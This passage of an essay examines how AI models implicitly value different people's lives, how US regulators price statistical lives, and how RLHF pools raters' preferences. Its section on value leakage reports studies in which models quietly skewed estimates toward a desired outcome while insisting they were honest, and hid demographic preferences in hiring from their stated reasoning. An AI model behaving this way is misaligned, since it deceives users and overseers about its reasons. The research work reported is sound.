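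Newer models also differ from GPT-4o and from each other. *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (arctotherium, 2025), a pseudonymous blogger's rerun of the original code on models available in October 2025, found a pattern like GPT-4o's in Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 valued lives in different countries almost equally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash valued the highest-ranked nationality only 33 per cent above the lowest. Results for race and sex varied less between models. Most valued white people below other races and men below women, and GPT-5 valued a white life at about a twentieth of a life of any other race. Grok 4 Fast valued the races roughly equally, and the sexes too.

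These figures depend heavily on what the question counts. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white lives far less than others when asked about curing terminal illness, and about half as much when asked about years of healthy life. When asked about deaths, it valued them more than Middle Eastern lives, though many of its answers to that version were invalid. The rerun also had no neutral option and did not let the models reason. It is decent evidence that training does not inevitably produce country rates like GPT-4o's, but weaker evidence for any particular number.

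The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a related method to models from 2026, but it measures which countries a model trusts and whose influence it would welcome. The rankings don't show how much a model values the lives of people in those countries.

### Who gets the kidney?

The choices between countries have no human benchmark, since nobody asked people the same questions, but the choices between kidney patients do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same cases that earlier researchers had given members of the public. Two patients need one kidney, and they differ in age, in how much they drank before they fell ill or in how many people depend on them.

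When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly matched the human majority on age and drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched it less well on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, the opposite of what most people chose, and several other models favoured patients with more dependants only when age and drinking were equal. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini said that the models tend to focus on a single factor, while people balance several.

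The models were also far more consistent than people. About 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of a model's answers when Dickerson and colleagues put each case to it 60 times. The models also rarely chose a coin flip when offered one. This consistency matters even when a model agrees with the majority. If 70 per cent of people would favour the younger patient and a different person decided each case, the older patient would get the kidney 30 per cent of the time. A model that always sides with the majority would never give it to the older patient, so a mild preference in the population would become a complete bar for the patients it disfavours.

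The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the people had no particular medical training, so the comparison doesn't show how a current model would differ from a transplant surgeon. Dickerson and colleagues also found that further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices and made them express more indecision, though they still weren't undecided in the same cases as people.

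### From hypothetical answers to conduct

The exchange rates between lives come from questions that users are unlikely to ask, but He et al. and Priyanshu et al. tested models on tasks like those users give them. Whether the preferences implied by those rates carry over into ordinary tasks depends on the kind of task.

Models' preferences carry over into their advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank 72 entities that could receive donations. In separate conversations, they then asked the models which of two entities a user should give money to. The advice matched the rankings almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and the models were more likely to refuse to advise when they ranked the entities low. Part of this is unsurprising, because asking which entity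 a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have signalled that the models could use their own preferences.

Models do not necessarily work harder for outcomes they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found stable rankings in seven models, including rankings of lives by nationality and religion. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, reports that the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Work for a high-ranked outcome beat work for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do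 well produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time, so the test could detect extra effort.

For systems that trade off harms, the result on advice is the more worrying of the two, because a model that recommends which claim to check or which patient to call first can favor some people through its recommendations alone, even if it puts the same effort into every case.

There is some evidence that models make unequal choices in realistic work. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) cites hiring tests from 2025 in which models favoured female and Black candidates without mentioning it in their reasoning. Most of the exchange rates for race and sex favour the same groups, although nobody has shown that one pattern causes the other.

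Betley and colleagues also show why asking a model to explain itself is a poor way to check for bias. They asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that would lead to a donation. Claude models often adjusted the number until it crossed the threshold while insisting that their answer was honest. Comparing answers to prompts that differed in only one detail revealed the bias, which was often not apparent from the models' reasoning.

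### Local adjustment or bias?

Some differences between users are reasonable, because an hour's delay can cost a person an hour's pay, and pay differs between countries. If a model adjusts for that, its figures should follow local earnings and little else. He and colleagues ran a version of this check by fitting a line relating each model's figures to national output per person, adjusted for local prices. On average, 53 per cent of African countries were above the line, so the low African figures are about what output would predict. Only 28 per cent of Asian countries and 24 per cent of South American countries were above it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, no South American country was.

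So the continent with the lowest payments is not the one with the clearest sign of bias. This result depends on the benchmark, though. National output includes things that never reach a household, and the relationship may not be linear.

Income can't explain the exchange rates between lives, because several models' rates favour people in poorer countries. GPT-4o's choices put Nigerian lives above American ones, for example. But all five models in the study of waiting time put a lower average price on an African's hour than on a European's. The direction of the gap depends on what is at stake, so a developer can't fix the problem with a single correction in favour of one group.

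Even a model that tracked income perfectly would apply a contestable rule. Suppose one person earns $40,000 a year and another earns $120,000, or about $20 and $60 an hour. If a system pays each of them an hour's wages for an hour's delay, the richer person gets three times as much for the same wait. If it pays both $40, the poorer person gets two hours' wages and the richer one gets 40 minutes' worth. Both rules treat people equally in some sense, so a developer's instruction to treat everyone equally would not determine which one a model should follow. arctotherium urges developers to decide which exchange rates they want, publish them and test their models against them.

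It also matters whether the user is paying or being paid. If an agent assumes that a poor user places a low value on comfort, it will steer them towards a cheaper flight, which saves money they probably need. But if it assumes they place a low value on their time, it will accept a smaller payment for a delay, which saves money for whoever caused the delay.

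## Why do regulators use one value of life for everyone?

American regulators apply one value of a statistical life (VSL) to everyone, mainly because it is simple and because a lower figure for poorer people would seem insulting. Supporters also say that a uniform VSL shows equal respect and shifts resources towards the poor. Whether it helps the poor depends on who pays for the protection. When poorer people pay for it themselves, a uniform VSL can make them buy more than they want.

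### One figure for each agency

Under a 1993 executive order, US federal agencies estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules, in dollars where they can. If a rule saves lives, the analyst multiplies the expected number of deaths prevented by the agency's value of a statistical life (VSL), regardless of whose deaths they are. In 2023 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said agencies used an average VSL of $11 million to $12 million, with no distinction by age, income, race or gender.

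The US Department of Transportation now sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012. Each agency picks its own VSL, so the value is uniform within an agency but not across the government. For 2022, the department's VSL was $12.5 million and the EPA's was $10.7 million, so a death in a car crash counted for more than a death from polluted air.

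The department raises its figure each year with prices and real incomes. Hemel (2022) points out in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance* that since 2013 the department has assumed that the VSL grows in proportion to income (an income elasticity of 1.0). It applies this assumption across years but not across people, so it uses a higher VSL for Americans in 2025 than for Americans in 2012, partly because they are richer, but the same VSL for a surgeon and a cleaner in 2025.

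Agencies have departed from uniformity more over age than over income. Until recently, Consumer Product Safety Commission guidance valued a child's statistical life at twice an adult's. Several economists objected, and the commission cited some of them in a Federal Register notice (2026). The commission now uses one figure for all ages, according to Power 107's *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children’s lives*, and its acting chairman said that the rest of the federal government does too. That slightly overstates the uniformity, since Hemel notes that several health agencies have at least partly switched to valuing years of life, which usually gives an older person's death a lower value.

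### Who pays for the safety?

Take the $9 safety measure that cuts each person's risk of death by one in a million. A regulator with a uniform VSL would use the average of the two groups, $12 million, and value the measure at $12 a person. It passes with $3 to spare. By their own valuations, the two groups fare very differently:

| Per person | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the measure | $6 | $18 |
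| Net gain if each person pays the $9 | −$3 | +$9 |
| Net gain if outsiders pay | +$6 | +$18 |

If the people a regulation protects also pay for it, each member of the poorer group gives up $9 for protection worth $6 to them. If outsiders pay, the poorer group gains, but its members would rather have had the $9 in cash.

Using each group's own VSL would not change the decision on a measure that covers everybody, because the average benefit is still $12. It would matter if the regulator could require the measure for the richer group and exempt the poorer one. That would leave poorer people $3 a head better off and cost richer people nothing.

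*Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) uses this logic to distinguish subsidies from regulations. In its examples, poor people have a VSL of $1 million and rich people $20 million, and the government uses $10 million for everyone. Suppose the government funds local projects that reduce risk, and a community must show that its project's benefits justify the cost. Residents of a poor community would each pay $10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, but the government acts as if they would pay $100. More of their projects therefore qualify, and they are very unlikely to end up worse off unless the money is taken from something they need more.

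Now suppose the government requires a safety feature in every car and buyers bear the full cost. If regulators use the same $10 million value of life, a poor buyer can have to pay up to $100 for something worth $10 to them. *The value of a statistical life* (Sunstein, 2013) calls cases where the beneficiaries pay the "Easy Cases". Forcing people to buy protection they consider a bad deal hardly helps them.

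Many regulations fall somewhere in between. A rule to protect construction workers, paid for by fairly wealthy customers, is legally a regulation but works like a subsidy for the workers, provided that employers don't recover the cost through lower wages or fewer jobs. With air pollution, poor people may pay part of the cost and get part of the benefit. In one of Sunstein's examples, they pay 49 per cent of an $800 million cost and get 2 per cent of a $1 billion benefit, so they probably lose. In another, they pay 51 per cent of $100 million and get 98 per cent of $2 billion. Even if that $2 billion values every life at the pooled $10 million, so that poor people's share is worth only a tenth as much to them, they get about $196 million of benefit for $51 million. The legal form of a policy is only a rough guide to who pays and who benefits, which is what matters.

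Poor people may not always lose when they pay for safety, because they may not know how large a risk is or may give too little weight to the future. Sunstein accepts this but wants evidence in each case, and he adds that it could not justify making poor people spend as much on safety as rich people do. Hemel cites American surveys from 1981 to 2002 in which people on lower incomes often supported health and safety regulation more strongly than people on higher incomes. These results are some evidence against the view that such rules force unwanted safety on the poor, although respondents may not have considered the price.

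When an AI system decides benefit claims, claimants are in roughly the same position as the car buyers, because they get the shorter wait and also suffer the wrongful refusals. In the survey by Dong and colleagues, claimants would tolerate fewer extra errors than non-claimants for the same cut in the wait. An agency that applied the whole public's average trade-off between speed and accuracy would therefore give claimants a faster and less accurate system than they would choose.

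### The rear-view camera rule

Hemel tested the effect of a uniform VSL on a real regulation. In 2014 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, required rear-view cameras in new vehicles to stop drivers from backing over people. It expected the cameras to prevent 13 to 15 deaths a year. Counting each injury as a fraction of a death gave 19.5 to 30.1 "equivalent lives", worth $205 million to $316 million at $10.5 million each. Reduced property damage and other savings raised the total benefit to between $265 million and $396 million a year, but the cameras would cost $546 million to $620 million.

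The agency adopted the rule anyway, arguing that many of the victims were young children and that the driver was often a relative or carer. It had not put a dollar value on either consideration.

Hemel then estimated how the rule would affect households at different incomes. He assumed that carmakers would pass the whole cost on to buyers, and divided it according to how many vehicles households at each income level own. About 41 per cent of victims were close relatives of the driver, so he divided that share of the lives saved in the same way and the rest evenly across the population. For the main comparison he used a middle cost estimate of about $380 million, which assumes that half the vehicles would have had a suitable display screen without the rule.

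He did the calculation once with a VSL proportional to income and once with the same VSL for everyone. To get a weighted total, he multiplied each household's gain or loss by an equity weight equal to the mean household income ($67,000) divided by the household's own income.

| | VSL proportional to income | Same VSL for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest households | Net loss | Net gain |
| Richest households | Net gain | Net loss |
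| Total, unweighted | −$9 million | −$37 million |
| Total, with equity weights | −204 million units | +56 million units |

The rule looks regressive with a VSL that varies with income and progressive with a uniform one, even though the cameras, victims and costs are the same in both columns. The second column assumes that a poor household values its safety as much in dollars as the average household does. If it would pay much less, the column overstates its gain, which is one reason Hemel rejects combining equity weights with a uniform VSL.

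The first column is also uncertain. It assumes an elasticity of 1.0, while Viscusi and Masterman put the American figure at 0.5 to 0.7. A lower elasticity would raise poor households' VSL and shrink their loss, perhaps to nothing. Hemel also cites an elasticity of 2.24 for workers at the 10th percentile of family income, which would have the opposite effect. All of these results assume that buyers pay. If carmakers' shareholders bore the cost instead, he thinks the rule would probably be highly progressive, because the richest tenth of households own about 90 per cent of American shares.

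### Why keep a uniform figure anyway?

Hemel defends the present practice of using one value of a statistical life and no equity weights, but his reasons are practical. He concedes that the practice has weak foundations because it measures neither efficiency, which would require each person's own willingness to pay, nor welfare, which would require attention to who gains and who loses.

He doesn't base it on equal respect, because the principle that all lives have equal value doesn't specify the unit for measuring that value. In the two-group example, the group-specific VSLs are $6 million for the poorer group and $18 million for the richer one. Each equals 150 years of a member's income, so the two lives have equal value in years of income. The pooled VSL of $12 million gives them equal value in dollars, but it equals 300 years' income for the poorer person and 100 for the richer one.

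Equal dollar values look much more compelling when lives are traded against lives. Hemel imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either 99,999 average Americans or one chief executive with 100,000 times their income. If the average VSL is $10 million and VSL is proportional to income, the chief executive counts for $1 trillion and the crowd for $10 million less, yet hardly anybody would save the chief executive. One can reply that income-based VSLs only describe how much of their own money people would give up for their own safety, and so have no bearing on this choice. I find that reply convincing, but it also limits where such VSLs apply. An AI system that allocates kidneys or ambulances is not spending the patients' money, so a richer patient's greater willingness to pay is no reason to favour them.

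The fear that group-specific values would insult people is better grounded. A VSL that followed willingness to pay would be 9 to 18 times as high for the richest 1 per cent as for everyone else. Hemel worries that if such figures were published, people with lower ones would think the government cares less about them, and that officials who use the lower figures every day might come to believe it too. Kniesner and Viscusi add that people feel losses keenly, so a group whose figure is below the average or below another group's will think the government has devalued their lives. The EPA met this reaction in 2003, when it tried a lower VSL for older people.

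But much of the insult comes from publishing separate dollar figures, and an agency can reach the same decisions without them. Hemel describes a method that gives every life the same value in units of welfare and converts only the other costs and benefits, with larger weights for poorer people. It gives the same recommendations as a weighted analysis with income-based VSLs. He also doubts that many people would have seen a decision not to require cameras as a slight against the poor. The rate at which an AI system trades off lives is usually implicit, which avoids the insult only until somebody measures the rate, as researchers did with GPT-4o.

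A uniform VSL is simpler for regulators to use because the analyst needs to know only how many deaths a rule prevents, and not the incomes of the people it saves. Income information can be hard to find. The highway agency investigated 50 backing accidents in detail, but its summary gave no information about the income of drivers or victims. Extra assumptions also give officials more room to favour the rule they already want. And if the analysis becomes too expensive, agencies may avoid it, for instance by splitting a rule into pieces that each fall below the $100 million a year threshold for a compulsory full analysis.

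Gathering data is less of an obstacle for many AI systems, which already hold information about their users' incomes or can infer it. But there is still room to choose convenient assumptions. A uniform VSL saves work only until someone asks whom it helps, because answering that requires the same data on incomes, costs and benefits.

Hemel's last argument is that a president who wants to help the poor can do far more through taxes than through safety rules. This is a stronger argument against equity weights than for a uniform VSL. One common defence of the uniform VSL is that it promotes equality, and Legal Planet's *Can We Use Regulation to Reduce Inequality?* (2023) describes it as a built-in but controversial feature that does so. But if redistribution belongs in the tax system, this is not much of a reason to keep a uniform VSL. Hemel's argument is also weaker for a hospital or a company,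 which has no control over taxes.

### Hidden subsidies and deficits

Kniesner and Viscusi accept the uniform VSL as a starting point but want regulators to see how much it already favours some groups. To show this, they divide the uniform VSL by a person's own VSL. In the two-group example, the ratio is 2 for the poorer group ($12 million ÷ $6 million) and about 0.67 for the richer one. They call a ratio above 1 a subsidy and one below 1 a deficit.

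Pooling can change the result of a cost-benefit test when a measure protects only one group. A measure that costs $9 a person and protects only the poorer group fails at that group's own VSL but passes at the pooled one. If a measure costs $15 a person and protects only the richer group, it passes only at that group's own VSL.

Kniesner and Viscusi calculate the ratio for American workers using a uniform VSL of $11 million. With an elasticity of 1.0, it is 1.9 at the 10th percentile of earnings and 0.4 at the 90th. With an elasticity of 0.6, the ratios are 1.4 and 0.5. The ratio for the median worker is 1.3 among Hispanic workers, 1.2 among Black workers, 1.1 among women, 0.9 among men and 0.7 among Asian workers. These group ratios, like the VSLs used to calculate them, reflect only earnings.

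"Subsidy" is a misleading word when people pay for their own protection. For a low-paid car buyer, a ratio of 1.9 means that the regulator may make them pay up to 1.9 times what the safety is worth to them. Kniesner and Viscusi deal with this in the fifth of their six guidelines, which say, in substance:

1. Judge fairness by the rate at which a policy trades money for risk, and not by the level of risk that each group ends up with.
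2. Start with a uniform VSL for every reduction in the risk of death.
3. If some groups are to get a different VSL, take account of the subsidy or deficit they already have, use the same adjustment in every agency, and report what it costs in efficiency.
4. Base adjustments on a few criteria such as income, and not on race or ethnicity. Any adjustment for age should follow willingness to pay and not years of life remaining.
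5. Where the beneficiaries are in effect paying for a policy, use their own values and not the average.
6. Study how outcomes differ between groups, to find gaps in policy.

The second and fifth guidelines conflict for most consumer products. Viscusi once argued that the Federal Aviation Administration should be free to set a higher VSL than other transport agencies, because people who fly are richer than average and pay for safety through their fares. The same reasoning would allow lower safety standards for cheap cars, but Kniesner and Viscusi urge caution there because buyers expect even a used car to meet a reasonable standard.

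The fifth guideline is also unclear when a product protects people who didn't buy it. About 59 per cent of the people hit by reversing vehicles are not close relatives of the driver. A buyer's willingness to pay for a reversing camera may leave out much of its value to a neighbour's child. The same is true of software that brakes for pedestrians.

Another objection to their first guideline is that an equal price for risk can leave a group in much more danger than others if it is expensive to protect. Kniesner and Viscusi reply that equalising risks could cost a great deal and do little good. They cite a study of more than 1,100 hazardous waste sites, which found that choosing clean-ups by their costs and benefits would also have done more for disadvantaged groups. The finding doesn't show that the same approach would help disadvantaged groups elsewhere.

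### When a harm has no price

In January 2026, in a rule on emissions from gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air. According to *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), a February account by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the agency said its dollar figures had implied more certainty than was justified. It said it would stop producing them while it considered other methods, but would still estimate the cut in emissions. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency continues to count the costs to industry.

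Uncertainty about a benefit is normally a reason to give a range. The highway agency gave one for the cameras, and the Congressional Research Service describes agencies that repeated their calculations with higher and lower VSLs. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that no longer estimating the value of avoided deaths effectively sets it at zero. In the two-group example, the dollar totals would then count neither group's lives. They would show a cost of $9 a person and no benefit, so the measure would fail for both groups.

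Officials can still consider a benefit that has no price. Even on the most favourable figures, the cameras' costs exceed their measured benefits by $150 million a year. By requiring them, the highway agency acted as if the considerations it had left out were worth at least that much.

Such a choice still implies an exchange rate between money and deaths prevented. The $9 measure breaks even at $9 ÷ (1/1,000,000), or $9 million per death prevented, so an official who approves it acts on a VSL of at least that much. The Congressional Research Service found agencies openly doing this kind of break-even analysis. That analysis requires an estimate of deaths prevented, which tonnes of emissions alone don't provide.

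Leaving the harm unpriced may also affect groups unequally. Hemel cites evidence that the same exposure to air pollution harms poorer people's health more, possibly because more of them are already ill or lack access to health care. But the evidence on who gains overall from pollution rules is mixed. One study he cites found that two EPA air-quality standards increased inequality because the benefits went disproportionately to cities, where incomes are higher.

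Automated systems have less room for this kind of judgement. If developers leave a harm out of the score that a system maximises, the system gives that harm zero weight and will accept any amount of it for a tiny improvement in something the score includes. Unless a person reviews the decision or a separate rule limits the harm, nothing corrects the omission as an official who noticed it could.

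## What happens when an AI system learns from pooled preferences?

Developers of language models rarely write by hand the score that a system is trained to maximise. They estimate it from thousands of people's choices between possible answers, which pools those people's preferences into a single valuation. When there are only two possible answers, the trained system favours the one that most of those people preferred, almost regardless of how much the minority cares. Other training methods protect minorities better, but some let a small or erratic group decide the outcome.

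### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe its three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes pairs of answers, and people say which of each pair they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score.
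3. Developers train the language model to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had after step 1.

The second step does the pooling. The reward model assumes that if two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, a person will prefer the first with probability

e^(*r*₁) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂))

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The model's input includes the question and the answers but not who chose between them, so one set of scores has to account for everyone's choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the preferences of a "mythical user". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model, but they show that it gives the same result in their setting.

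### Eighty per cent against twenty

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer answer A, which leaves the grant out, and 20 per cent prefer answer B, which mentions it. Suppose also that A is worth 1 unit more than B to each well-off user, and B is worth 10 units more than A to each poorer one. Among 100 users, the well-off would gain 80 units in total from getting A instead of B, and the poorer users would gain 200 from getting B instead of A.

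If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 80 per cent of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores A higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The gap would still be 1.39 if the grant were worth 1,000 units to each poorer user.

The last step of training can make this worse. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the best-scoring model gives A with odds of e^(1.39/*k*) to 1, where *k* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The odds are 4 to 1 at *k* = 1, the same as among the users, but about a million to one at *k* = 0.1, so the poorer users almost never hear about the grant.

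The result also depends on who gives the feedback:

| Share of comparisons made by people who prefer B | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 |
| 20% | 1.39 |
| 40% | 0.41 |
| 60% | −0.41 |

A group's share of the sample therefore acts as a weight on its preferences, even though developers may not have chosen that weight. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the pooled reward model's error for a group has a minimum size, which rises as the group's share falls and as its preferences become more distinctive. The weight depends on the share of comparisons, so someone who rates ten times as many answers has ten times the influence, and people who are affected by the system but never rate anything have no influence.

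Real people are less consistent than this, and how often they pick each option partly reflects how much they care. Suppose each person chooses according to the same formula as the reward model, and the stakes shrink to 0.1 units for well-off users and 1 unit for poorer ones. Well-off users pick A only 52 per cent of the time, because they hardly care, while poorer users pick B 73 per cent of the time. B wins 53 per cent of all comparisons, so the reward model correctly ranks B above A. At the original stakes of 1 and 10, A still wins 58 per cent of comparisons.

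Gölz and colleagues prove that hesitation can't fully solve the problem. Suppose each person makes one comparison, and people choose correctly 99.3 per cent of the time when the difference between two answers is as large as possible. For some populations, no training method can then achieve more than about 40 per cent of the average benefit that a developer who knew everyone's true preferences could achieve. RLHF can do even worse, especially when the penalty for drifting limits what training can change. These are worst cases, though, and nobody has measured how much benefit deployed models lose this way.

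Pooling works better when disagreement is mostly noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. This condition is plausible for the tone of an email, but much less so for a benefit, a medicine or a safety warning that a few people badly need and most don't.

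### More than two answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs of answers are compared equally often, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With three or more answers, pooling no longer amounts to majority rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of voting rules in machine learning, points out that a Borda count can reject an option that would beat every other option head to head.

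For example, suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to each of the other answers, so A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so the reward model puts B first. Without C, A would have come first, so developers can change which answer wins by choosing which losing answers to include.

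Here the Borda count selects B, which is arguably a good compromise because nobody ranks it last. But the method also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 raters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40 per cent and A wins.

### Averaging individual moral models

In an earlier proposal, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) modelled each person's preferences separately before combining them. They used about 18 million choices that 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website about whom a driverless car should spare. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. They estimated a weight for each feature for each person, then averaged the weights across people. In an unavoidable crash, the car would score each outcome with the average weights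 and choose the one with the highest score.

On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. This shows that averaging is a good shortcut for holding the vote, but not that the individual models were right. They probably weren't very accurate, since the website had only about 14 choices per person, and in simulations even 30 choices per person led to the correct winner only 84 per cent of the time.

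Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked what averaging does to a minority. In their model there are two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, so that the wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average is an arrow somewhere between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority's share of disputed decisions is then:

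(angle between the average and the majority) ÷ (angle between the minority and the majority)

For a minority of 30 per cent, the formula gives:

| Decisions on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 17% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 83% | 13% |
| 94% | 4% |

When an AI system learns from pooled preferences, a minority whose views are close to the majority's has nearly proportional influence on the result. A minority with very different views has almost none, because opposing preferences mostly cancel out and what remains favors the majority.

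If people misreport their preferences, the minority can lose all its influence over the average. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches the majority's true preferences. If the two sides reach a stable outcome, in which neither could do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Sometimes there is no stable outcome. With a minority of 30 per cent, this happens only if the groups disagree on more than about 86 per cent of decisions, but with a minority of 45 per cent, the threshold falls to about 70 per cent.

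Demographic groups usually differ much less than the groups in the bottom rows of the table. Welfare claimants and non-claimants, for example, were only a fifth of a standard deviation apart in their ratings of AI. If people report their preferences honestly, averaging would probably give such groups influence roughly in proportion to their size. To cheat, people must know roughly what others will say and care about the result. Paid raters are unlikely to meet these conditions, but they are more likely to be met if a public chatbot learns from its users' feedback and a campaign group organises those users.

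The obvious fixes have their own problems. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their preferences gives the minority influence exactly proportional to its size, and nobody gains by lying. But few people would want a stranger's views to settle a life-or-death decision, and the system could treat two people with identical cases differently by chance.

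### Models trained on different groups' feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether it matters in practice whose feedback a model learns from. Their study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, was published at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. A model without safety training wrote the answers.

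The groups rated the answers differently. Men found them 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 per cent more than White participants did. (These figures come from a regression on a five-point scale and probably describe odds, so the gaps in points are smaller.)

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on each group's ratings separately, using the same number of ratings from each group. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results:

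| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative feedback | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black feedback | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male feedback | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The three differences are 3 to 5 percentage points, and all are statistically significant. Which group gave feedback on one quality had no detectable effect on the other. The differences probably arose because groups that were more easily satisfied with the original answers gave the models less reason to change. They don't show that White or liberal raters understand emotional awareness better. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but they are also a pooled standard, and a Black or conservative judge might have scored the same models differently.

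Technical choices made a larger difference than the choice of group. Compared with the untrained models, training changed toxicity by these amounts:

| How developers combined or recorded the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's answer | −0.146 |
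| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Keep every rating, yes or no | −0.198 |

The result for full agreement partly reflects a lack of data, because raters disagreed about 85 per cent of the time. But averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, and averaging reduced toxicity nearly 50 per cent more than majority voting did. If two raters find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, a majority vote discards the third opinion, while an average keeps part of it. So the rule for combining ratings can decide whether a minority's objection has any effect, even in a balanced sample. Ali and colleagues didn't check which groups' objections the majority vote discarded, so the experiment doesn't show that any one group lost out.

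Adding emotional awareness as a second training goal also shrank the reduction in toxicity from 0.243 to 0.159. When the team replaced DPO with another training method, training on both goals reduced toxicity by only 0.020.

Raters in the same group often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on toxicity. A model trained on "conservative feedback" has therefore learned from often conflicting judgments.

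### Maximising the worst-off group's score

Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward model for each group and then training the system to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. If *r*_g is group *g*'s reward model and π is the system's way of answering, the objective is:

maximise over π: min over *g* of (average *r*_g under π) − *k* × (drift from the original model)

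An algorithm can sort people into groups by the pattern of their choices, without using demographic labels. But this requires groups with distinct patterns, and the survey of welfare claimants found no clear clusters of this kind.

In one test by Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-2, a small language model, wrote film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short ones and didn't care about tone. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but not short. The researchers report that their method served both groups better, both in this test and on a larger model. But this is an easy case because a short, positive review satisfies both groups, whereas a benefits system can't be both faster and more careful in the same way.

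When preferences conflict, the method can give odd results. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the chatbot gives answer A with probability *p*. Well-off users get *p* units on average, and poorer users get 10(1 − *p*). The smaller of these two averages is largest when *p* is 10/11, so the chatbot mentions the grant only about 9 per cent of the time. Poorer users gain so much from each mention that a few mentions are enough to raise their average benefit to that of well-off users. The total benefit for 100 users is about 91 units, compared with 80 from never mentioning the grant and 200 from always mentioning it.

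Even that answer depends on where each group's scale starts. Comparisons show only the differences between scores, so shifting all of a group's scores by the same amount fits its choices equally well. If developers subtract 5 from the poorer users' scores, the best *p* falls to 5/11 and the chatbot mentions the grant 55 per cent of the time, although nobody's choices have changed. To identify the worst-off group, developers have to decide what counts as zero for each group, because they can't work that out from comparisons alone.

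### Group-robust training

A related method looks at how badly a model predicts each group's choices. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives an objective that mixes the average group with the worst one:

minimise (1 − χ) × (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ × (largest loss of any group)

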